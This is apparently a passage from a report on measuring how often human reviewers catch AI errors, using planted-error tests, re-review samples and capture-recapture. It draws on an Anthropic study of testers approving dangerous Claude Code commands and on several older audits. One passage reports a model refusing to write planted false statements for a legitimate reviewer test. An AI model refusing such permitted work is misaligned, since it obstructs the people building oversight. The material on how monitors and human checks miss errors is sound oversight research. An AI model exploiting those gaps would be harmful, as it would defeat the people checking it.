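Suppose the benefits office plants 400 errors over a year. Appeals that claimants won show what kinds of mistake the AI makes, and the planted errors should come in similar proportions. The tester should also record whether each error is visible, meaning that the caseworker's screen contains the evidence against it. A test that uses only visible errors estimates *d*, the share of them that caseworkers notice. If the test also includes invisible errors in their natural proportion, it estimates the whole catch rate, *v* × *d*, where *v* is the share of errors that are visible.

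Unfair outputs take more preparation to plant because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. The unfairness may also not be visible in a single file. If the AI proposes a fraud check for one claimant but not for an otherwise identical claimant of another nationality, neither proposal looks wrong by itself, so the same caseworker would have to see both to notice the unfairness.

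Next, the tester makes the cases, most simply by changing one thing in a real, correct file, such as turning an income of €1,240 into €2,140. Asking the AI to make the mistake may not work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a test of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. When they told the model to say something false about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now let the model write its draft normally, then have a program insert the errors.

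The tester then adds the cases to the ordinary queue at random times, fewer than two a day among about 400 proposals. Caseworkers can know that the programme exists, as long as they can't tell which cases are tests.

A planted error must never take effect. The office's software should hold each altered proposal after the caseworker has decided, and send the claimant the correct decision on the usual day. Someone also has to check that no planted error has taken effect, because one that did could stop a claimant's benefit.

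The office needs to set its scoring rules before it sees any results. A caseworker who returns a planted case because of a missing signature has stopped the wrong decision but hasn't found the wrong income. The office could count stopped decisions and found errors separately. The last step is to tell caseworkers which cases were tests and what they missed. How the office gives this feedback can change how many errors they catch later.

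### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic followed much the same procedure in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was false, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved the command.

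The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in who took part, is about 11.6% to 15.8%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including nearly all of those the testers caught.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue or habit, but it may also reflect differences between the two groups. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be over-represented in the late group. Choosing at random when the command appeared would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

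Developers might do better on their own projects because they have files to lose, while the testers had no personal stake in the code. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

The commands were also obviously dangerous. Subtler ones would presumably have got past more people, and perhaps past the automated check too. Developers have an advantage over software when the danger depends on something only they know, such as whether anyone still needs the contents of a folder, but they have no such knowledge of a made-up project.

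Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the people or the software. The software doesn't block everything, since at Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, only about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the announcement the next day, accepted that people tire of approving prompts but doubted the company's claims about resisting hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

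These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how developers behave in general. But the main finding probably still holds, because even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

### Ethics boards, a forensic laboratory and a medical journal

People tested other kinds of reviewers with planted errors long before anyone reviewed AI output, and those tests show what the method can and can't establish.

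In the United States, an institutional review board must approve many kinds of research on people before it starts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, invented a medical device company and a device for healing after surgery, then sent a study protocol to three real boards. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board approved the study by seven votes to none and called the device "probably very safe". The other two rejected it, and one of their members described it as the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

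We can infer almost nothing about ethics boards in general from two catches out of three. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 99%, and the GAO had picked boards with light paperwork. But the test did reveal a specific failure. The company had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and the approving board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. According to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, the board was Coast IRB, which admitted its mistake and promised to reform its reviews.

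The result also depends on which fault the tester counts. Two of the three boards rejected the study of the unsafe device and asked for the animal test results and a surgical diagram, but none questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has routinely planted test cases in its analysts' work since 2015. Accredited laboratories must test their analysts, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain that the centre first studied how evidence reaches each section so that its invented cases would arrive the same way. The quality division creates the samples and knows the expected answers. Hundl and colleagues report that it submitted 973 samples from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only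 51 of those as tests, just under 6%. That count excludes any analysts who suspected a test but didn't say so.

Tests of Houston's firearms examiners show why scoring rules matter. The examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and may also answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no unsatisfactory results in 570 determinations. But where the true answer was known to be a match or a non-match, examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive, rising to 74% for non-matches. Their definite answers were therefore all correct, but they gave one in only about 60% of these comparisons. A laboratory that published only the accuracy of its definite answers would look considerably better than one that published only how often it gave them.

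The same choice arises in AI review whenever a reviewer can refer a case to someone else. If the benefits office counts every referral as a catch, caseworkers can score well by referring anything difficult, but counting none penalises caseworkers who sensibly ask for help. The office could report referrals separately, along with what the supervisor then did.

The largest of these older tests took place at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). Its staff and their colleagues disguised three published reports of medical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. They sent the papers to 607 of the journal's peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise on whether to publish. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors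 (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

After the first paper, some reviewers were trained, either in a one-day workshop or with a package they worked through at home. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the trial's main report, found that the trained groups identified 2.96 and 3.14 major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for reviewers' initial performance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* likewise concludes that training may help slightly, and rates the evidence as low-certainty.

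The reviewers' advice to the editor was better than these averages suggest. On the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejection, although they had reported fewer than a quarter of the major errors. The recommendation may matter most to an editor. Similarly, catching one error may be enough in the benefits office if it leads someone to recheck the whole case. But if caseworkers correct only the error they noticed and approve the rest, every missed error matters.

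Training also raised the share of reviewers who recommended rejection, to 92% in the group that used the package at home. But all three papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. Without some sound papers in the test, the journal couldn't tell from the recommendations whether training made reviewers better judges or just harsher ones.

### Telling sensitivity from caution

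Signal detection theory measures sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish wrong outputs from sound ones, separately from response bias, which is how readily they flag any output. Langer and colleagues propose applying it to human oversight of AI, and argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either quantity. For example, a clearer screen might increase caseworkers' sensitivity, while extra paperwork for each rejection would mainly affect their response bias.

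The usual model imagines that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong outputs produce more of it on average, but the amounts vary from case to case, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags every case above a certain threshold. Two formulas then recover the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold from the catch rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

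**d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)**

**c = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]**

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% is below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

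A d′ of 0 means that reviewers flag sound and wrong outputs at the same rate, and higher values mean that they distinguish the two better. The threshold measure c is 0 when reviewers miss wrong outputs at the same rate as they flag sound ones, and positive when they are reluctant to flag. d′ is unrelated to *d* in the four-step formula.

In the benefits office, caseworkers catch 152 of the 400 planted errors, or 38%. The office already knows from its ordinary records that they flag about 1.5% of sound proposals. Since z(0.38) is −0.31 and z(0.015) is −2.17, d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 1.2. The caseworkers can tell wrong proposals from sound ones reasonably well, but they need strong evidence before they send one back.

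The office could therefore catch more errors without making anyone more perceptive, by encouraging caseworkers to act on weaker evidence.

| | Present threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 38% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Threshold, c | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The catch rate rises to 60%, but caseworkers now flag about 5% of sound decisions, and the number of needless second looks grows from about 1,500 a year to more than 5,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how common real errors are. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the office sends back about three more sound decisions for each additional error it catches. If only one in 100 is wrong, it sends back about 17. It also depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Making 17 families wait an extra day may be justified if it prevents another family's income from being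 wrongly stopped, but not if it only corrects a misspelt address.

The calculation assumes that both bell curves have the same width and that the caseworker has some evidence about every error. An office with many invisible errors would fall short of 60%.

In a small test, a caseworker may catch every planted error, which makes *h* equal to 1 and z(*h*) infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of planted errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. They also place true but surprising statements next to the errors to measure false alarms.

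Planting 400 errors gives a fairly precise estimate of the whole office's catch rate, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 43%, but not of each caseworker's. If 20 caseworkers shared the errors equally, each would see 20. Someone who caught eight of those could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%, so a ranking of caseworkers would mostly reflect luck.

We can't calculate d′ for Anthropic's experiment because it has no false-alarm rate. As a rough guess, the testers' d′ would be about 0.8, well below the caseworkers', if they refused safe commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general. If they refused safe commands as often as planted ones, 13.6% of the time, d′ would be zero and their 143 catches would be no better than chance.

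### Planted errors that differ from real ones

In another BMJ test, Richard Smith, then the journal's editor, sent a paper with eight inserted errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers and did not know it was a test. She later complained that she had listed three fatal flaws, explained that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted a fuller list, but the journal never asked for one. She suspected that many other reviewers had also said enough to get the paper rejected and then gone back to their jobs.

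The complaint is fair, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge in their report of the 607-reviewer trial that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But early stopping can't explain all the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they reported fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of the others. An operator can avoid the problem of early stopping by planting only one error in each case, as Anthropic did.

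Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A tester who needs 400 errors will be tempted to make them all by changing numbers, because that is quick. Suppose the benefits office had planted far more wrong incomes than its AI produces.

| Type of error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong income figure | 200 | 110 | 55% | 20% |
| Misapplied rule | 120 | 30 | 25% | 40% |
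| Overlooked document | 80 | 12 | 15% | 40% |

The overall result would still be 152 out of 400, or 38%. But weighting each type by its share of real errors gives a catch rate of only 27%. The office can make this correction if it has a good idea of what its real errors are, but not for a type of error that nobody has discovered, because nobody will have thought to plant it.

Weighting also doesn't help if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones of the same type. To check, the office could mix planted errors with errors from successful appeals and ask an experienced caseworker from elsewhere to pick out the planted ones. If the caseworker does much better than chance, the planted errors aren't realistic enough.

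People who recognise a test may behave differently. Neuman and colleagues note that announced tests of forensic analysts may inflate accuracy, partly because analysts can treat them differently from casework, and that other researchers have criticised the tests as too easy. Recognition doesn't always improve accuracy, though. Some BMJ reviewers searched the literature and found that their papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. An operator could let reviewers report suspected tests, then calculate the catch rate with and without those cases.

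Reviewers may also hand the checking to a second AI. In simulations, Peh and colleagues gave a language model a draft with planted errors and the source material, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A caseworker who pastes the file into a chatbot could do very well in the test without reading anything. If caseworkers check real cases the same way, the result is still an accurate measure of how well the office catches errors, but it is no longer good evidence about the caseworkers themselves.

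### Why people miss rare errors

Most AI outputs in a well-run service are correct, which makes the wrong ones harder to catch. In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30 or 40% when only the frequency of targets changes. Earlier studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as in students.

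Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity hardly changed, so they could apparently still tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were more common. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

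Planting errors makes errors more common, so it can raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the experimenters mixed in 50 more trials with a known T, and showed the students the right answer after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

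In a second experiment, the benefit was limited to the type of target planted. Students searched for either a T or an O, and when every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items resembling the target planted most often. Reading a benefits file is a different task from scanning letters on a screen, but something similar could easily happen there. If the office keeps planting wrong incomes, caseworkers will learn to check incomes, and their test results will improve every year while they miss misapplied rules as often as before. Varying the types of planted error should help.

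It is less clear whether planted errors make people better at detecting errors or only more willing to flag them. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested planting in a simplified cancer-screening task with laboratory volunteers, not radiologists. They added cases with known targets, raising the share of cases that contained a target from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read each image. In their more realistic experiment, the volunteers caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms and think a real gain in sensitivity is more likely. But their task produced so few false alarms that they couldn't calculate d′, a measure of sensitivity,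 and they might have missed a small increase in willingness to flag.

The 2026 studies report different effects of feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right strengthened the low-prevalence effect, shifting the threshold by almost one additional standard deviation, though the interval is wide (about 0.1 to 1.9). Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on planted cases, especially missed ones. In their fourth experiment, planting helped people find the commonly planted target even without feedback, but only the group that received feedback also got better at finding the rarely planted one.

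The two findings are consistent if the effect of feedback depends on how common it leads people to think errors are. People who get feedback on every case mostly learn that there was nothing to find, whereas feedback on planted cases shows them errors that were there. The benefits office should therefore show caseworkers the planted errors they missed, but it has less reason to notify them each time a routine approval turns out to be correct.

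Planting errors can distort the office's result more when the AI makes few real ones. If the AI makes 5,000 errors a year, 400 planted errors raise the share of wrong proposals only from 5% to 5.4%, which caseworkers are unlikely to notice. If it makes 500, the share nearly doubles, from 0.5% to 0.9%. Caseworkers might then become more alert, in which case the 38% would overstate how many errors they would catch without the test. The office could check by planting errors in some teams' cases first and comparing how many real errors each team finds before the others start. The distortion matters less if the office never stops planting errors, because any extra alertness then becomes part of its normal performance.

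## Estimating the errors that review missed

Planted errors show how well caseworkers catch the mistakes that a tester thought to plant. The errors that caseworkers miss in real proposals are harder to count. They usually go unrecorded, because normally nobody opens a file again once a caseworker at the benefits office has approved the proposal.

An evaluator can estimate how many errors review missed by examining a random sample of approved cases, by comparing what two reviewers found in the same cases, or by using an event that suddenly made everyone check more carefully. Anyone who has the files and a competent examiner should start with the random sample, because the other two methods require stronger assumptions.

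### Re-reviewing approved cases

Re-review is a second, independent check of a random sample of outputs that the first review approved. Suppose an experienced examiner at the benefits office draws 1,000 of the 98,000 approved decisions at random, reads each full file without time pressure, and finds 12 that are wrong. If the rest are like the sample, then

**missed errors ≈ 98,000 × 12 / 1,000 = 1,176**

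**catch rate ≈ 500 / (500 + 1,176) ≈ 30%**

The 500 caught errors need no estimating, because the office has already looked at every case that caseworkers sent back.

The sample contained only twelve errors, and another sample of 1,000 might easily have contained eight or seventeen. The 95% interval for the share of approved decisions that are wrong runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. That means between about 670 and 2,040 missed errors, and a catch rate between 20% and 43%.

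This is still a big improvement on the office's ordinary records, which were consistent with catch rates of both 5% and 50%. Based on the sample, the total number of errors is about 1,700, and almost certainly below 2,600. But the raw result of the planted-error test (38%) and the reweighted one (27%) both fall inside the interval, so we can't tell from the sample which was closer to the truth.

A larger sample would narrow the interval. If the examiner read 4,000 files and found 48 errors, it would be about 24% to 36%. At 15 minutes a file, reading them would take one person about six months, compared with six weeks for the first 1,000.

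Small samples are most misleading when they contain no errors. If a share *p* of approved decisions is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases without an error, the true error share could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

| Approved cases re-reviewed, no errors found | Error share could be as high as | Missed errors a year, up to | Catch rate, at least |
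|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,940 | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 980 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 294 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98 | 84% |

A manager who spot-checks 100 files and finds nothing wrong can't rule out that caseworkers are missing five out of every six errors.

The office can get a more precise estimate from the same number of files by sampling difficult cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Say 18,000 of the approved decisions concern complicated households and 80,000 concern simple ones, and the examiner reads 500 of each. She finds 25 errors in the complicated files (5%) and 2 in the simple ones (0.4%). Scaling each group separately gives an estimate of 900 + 320 = 1,220 missed errors. If the office ignored the oversampling and multiplied the overall error rate of 27 in 1,000 by 98,000, it would get 2,646, more than twice as many.

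### Mistakes by the second examiner

This estimate assumes that the examiner is right, and each error she finds adds 98 to the total. If she wrongly marks just 0.5% of the correct files as errors, about five of her twelve errors aren't real. The true number of misses would then be nearer 690, and the catch rate 42% rather than 30%. A third person should therefore confirm each of the twelve before they are used in the estimate. This takes an afternoon and is probably the most valuable part of the exercise.

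The examiner will also overlook some errors. To estimate how many, the office could take 50 of the errors that caseworkers caught during the year, restore the AI's original proposals, and mix them into her pile. If she finds 40 of the 50, she catches about 80%, so the sample probably contained about 15 errors rather than the 12 she found. The estimate then rises to 1,470 misses, and the caseworkers' catch rate falls to 25%. Even that rate is probably too high, because the 50 errors had already been caught once and are likely easier to spot than the ones caseworkers missed. Mixing them in also means the examiner can no longer assume that a colleague approved everything in front of her.

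Researchers could check the work of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, by remeasuring the factories' emissions. But nobody can measure "hardship", so the office should again report disputed judgments of that kind separately.

The examiner should also note whether the caseworker's screen showed the evidence against each decision. She reads the whole file, so her count includes errors that caseworkers could not have seen.

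### Thirty-two employers in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

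DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, reports that the department reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the department found, its catch rate was about 6%. Some companies may have had more than one violation. But even if two thirds of the 17 weren't violations, the department would have caught only about one in six. The auditors also found that staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which is a likely reason for the low catch rate.

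The result covers only the companies the department happened to review, so it isn't a violation rate for New York employers in general. Both reviews started from posted audits, so neither could identify employers that should have posted one but hadn't.

### Why successful appeals are a poor count of misses

The department relied heavily on complaints to learn of other violations. When the Comptroller's auditors called 311, the city's general hotline, to test how it handled calls about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, and those never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

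Appeals against benefit decisions also undercount missed errors, even when the post is delivered. Suppose that 700 of the office's 1,176 missed errors cost claimants money and the other 476 led to overpayments. Hardly anyone appeals because their benefit is too high. If one in ten of the 700 errors is reversed on appeal, the office learns of 70, about 6% of its misses. If its annual report counted only those 70 as misses, it would give a catch rate of 500 out of 570, or 88%.

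It is just as wrong to estimate the error rate from the share of appeals that succeed, because people mostly appeal when they have some reason to think the office made a mistake. If 200 people appeal and 70 win, then 35% of the appealed decisions were wrong, but we can't apply that rate to all decisions and conclude that caseworkers approve 34,000 wrong ones a year.

Trends in appeals are hard to interpret too. A new advice centre could double the number of successful appeals in a year, even if the AI improved that year. People who are ill, can't read the letter or don't know they can appeal will be under-represented however the office counts appeals, and errors may do them the most harm.

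Reversals are still useful as a minimum count of missed errors and as a source of examples, since each comes with a file that shows what went wrong. But some claimants win with new evidence that neither the AI nor the caseworker had, and those reversals don't reveal a missed error. The office will also have left out overpayments when it used successful appeals to decide which errors to plant. The errors found in re-review are a better guide to the right mixture to plant, although there are only 12.

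### Repeat inspections of American hospitals

The longest-running example of re-review comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. To get paid, a hospital must meet Medicare's safety and quality conditions, which it can show by passing a private accreditor's inspection. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, used to send state inspectors to a sample of these hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The state inspectors did their own full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found.

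CMS summarises the results as a "disparity rate", the share of repeat inspections in which the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. A serious deficiency is a failure to meet an entire Medicare condition, such as infection control. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives a rate of 42% for hospitals in the 2019 fiscal year and much lower rates for some other services. The last column shows a different calculation based on the report's counts.

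| Fiscal year 2019 | Repeat inspections | State found serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, as a share of deficient facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

On the disparity rate, the accreditors of home health agencies look five times better than the accreditors of hospitals. They did no better at finding problems. They simply inspected organisations that had fewer of them, partly because carers work in patients' own homes and there is no building to fail a fire inspection. (With only eight deficient agencies, the last 88% is very imprecise.)

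The disparity rate has the same defect as the approval rate, since both depend on how common errors are as well as on how many of them reviewers catch. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Medicare* (2004), showed that an accreditor could miss all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 and still score 18%, below the 20% at which CMS could take action. CMS accepted the report's recommendation to change the measure, but CMS's own 2025 report still divides by all inspections.

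The 88% is also harsh because an accreditor gets no credit for a hospital unless it cited something comparable for every serious deficiency the state found. In 2020 the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, had a disparity rate of 100% for five psychiatric hospitals, even though some of its findings matched the state's at all five. Counting individual deficiencies is fairer. GAO did this for 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, using repeat inspections from 2000 to 2002, and found that the Joint Commission had missed 167 of 241 serious deficiencies, or 69%. It missed 81% of the building and fire safety deficiencies and 60% of the patient care deficiencies.

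CMS warns that a high disparity rate doesn't necessarily mean the accreditor did poor work. A hospital can change in 60 days, and it may have prepared specially for the first visit. In a memo on new rules for accreditors, CMS (2026) complains that some of them gave hospitals advance notice of inspections or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected. The new rules forbid notice "of any type", according to ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), one accreditor's summary for its clients. A benefits file, by contrast, looks the same to the second examiner as to the first if the office keeps a copy of what it contained at the first examination.

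The state inspections weren't a very reliable standard for comparison either. Between 2000 and 2002, inspectors found serious deficiencies in over 45% of the hospitals they inspected in California, Illinois and Ohio, under 10% in Florida and New York, and none in Louisiana. Louisiana's hospitals may have been excellent, but even an accreditor that missed serious deficiencies there would have had a perfect score, because the state inspectors found none.

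GAO also criticised the sampling. Some hospitals were more likely to be picked than others, and CMS ignored this in its calculations. The same mistake more than doubled the benefits office's estimate in the example above. CMS gave Congress no margins of error. It had also cut its sampling target from 5% of accredited hospitals to 1%, which widened the margin on a typical estimate from about 6 percentage points either way to more than 11.

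CMS has given up repeat inspections. It carried out the last ones in early 2020, before the pandemic stopped them. Under new rules that take effect in June 2027, its observers will instead watch accreditors at work and calculate a "process disparity rate". Watching an inspector may well show why she misses things, which a repeat inspection can't. But inspectors are likely to be more thorough when observed, a weakness that GAO had noticed in one of the Joint Commission's own trials. The new method therefore looks worse for counting what inspectors miss in ordinary work.

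### Comparing what two reviewers found

The Joint Commission objected to GAO's analysis because it ignored serious problems that the Commission's inspectors had found and the state's hadn't. GAO replied that hospitals had probably fixed some of those problems before the state arrived. If both teams had inspected on the same day, the objection would have been valid, because the problems that only the Commission's inspectors found would show how much the state's inspectors miss. Both sets of findings can be used together to estimate how many problems neither team found.

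Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For reviewers, let *n*₁ be the number of errors that the first one finds, *n*₂ the number that the second finds in the same cases, and *m* the number that both find. The total is then approximately

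**N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m***

Suppose one caseworker finds 40 errors in a batch of proposals and another, working separately, finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second caught half of the errors the first found. If she caught half of all the errors, there were 60 in total. Together they found 50, so they both missed the other 10. This method works even if neither caseworker is especially good, which makes it useful in an office with no expert examiner.

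The benefits office has already used a version of this calculation. It mixed 50 caught errors into the examiner's pile to see how many of the errors caseworkers caught she would also catch. The resulting total of 1,970 errors matches the formula's result.

The problem with estimating missed errors from two reviewers' results is that it assumes the second reviewer is as likely to catch errors the first missed as errors the first caught. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers offers a rare way to test this assumption, because the company knew how many dangerous commands there were. It published enough data to show how the testers and its automated check each handled the same commands.

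| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An evaluator who didn't know the true total would estimate it as 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is only 7% too low. The error is much larger for the number the evaluator wants, which is how many dangerous commands got past both the testers and the check. Together they stopped 943, so the formula implies that 35 got past, when 110 actually did.

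The formula fails because the testers and the check tended to catch the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The most likely explanation is that some commands were more obviously dangerous, and so easier for both to recognise. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't publish results for individual commands.

A mixture of easy and hard errors can distort the estimate far more than it did here. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, each catch 90% of 100 easy errors and 10% of 100 hard ones. Each finds 100 errors (90 easy and 10 hard), and 82 of these are found by both (81 easy and 1 hard). The formula gives 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 errors. The reviewers have found 118 between them, so only about four seem to be left. There are actually 82 left, nearly all of them hard.

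Applying the formula to the easy and hard errors separately would give the right answer, 100 of each. An office can't sort errors by difficulty in advance, but it can sort them into wrong incomes, misapplied rules and overlooked documents. Applying the formula to each type separately should remove part of the problem.

The same overlap explains why a second reviewer often adds less than people expect. Putting a human tester behind Anthropic's automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught the commands that the check let through at their usual rate, they would have stopped about 16 more instead of six. In the invented example, each reviewer catches half of all errors, and together they catch 59%, rather than the 75% they would catch if their misses were independent. The AI Act's rule that two people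 must separately confirm a biometric match has the same weakness, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

Another AI model could serve as the second reviewer and read all 98,000 approved files cheaply. If it misreads the same payslips as the first AI, and caseworkers tend to miss those errors too, the formula will underestimate the number of missed errors.

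The two reviewers' findings can also overlap too little. If one specialises in incomes and the other in household rules, they will rarely find the same error, and the formula will give far too high a total. False alarms also inflate the total, because two reviewers seldom raise the same one, so someone must confirm each finding before the formula is applied. Where both reviewers look for the same things and their findings are real, the result is best read as a minimum, so a high estimate should be taken seriously but a low one, such as Anthropic's 35, shouldn't reassure readers.

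### Arthur Andersen's former clients

Outsiders usually can't review cases a second time. An economist who wants to know how much corporate fraud goes unnoticed, for example, can't re-audit a random sample of companies. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales instead used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also searching for the next Enron. So for a couple of years, these companies unexpectedly came under much closer scrutiny than others.

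The three economists start from a basic rule of probability:

**Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F)**

Pr(F) is the share of companies that commit fraud, and Pr(F, caught) is the share that commit fraud and are caught, which is publicly known. Pr(caught | F) is the catch rate, the share of frauds that come to light. The benefits office could use the same rule, dividing its 500 caught errors by a catch rate of 30% to get a total of about 1,700 errors.

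To estimate the catch rate, they make two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more and no less fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The catch rate in normal conditions is then

**Pr(caught | F) = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught**

For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, normal scrutiny would catch a third of frauds.

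The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny couldn't have deterred any of it. The estimated catch rate was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.34 for companies that had to restate their accounts for more than clerical reasons. It was higher for securities-fraud lawsuits (0.47) and for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator (0.52).

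Their best estimate, 0.33, combines the first two, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They prefer these two because a suspicious new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other wrongdoing, such as the price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's that led to one of the lawsuits. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10% committing it, whether or not it was ever discovered. These are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court decides.

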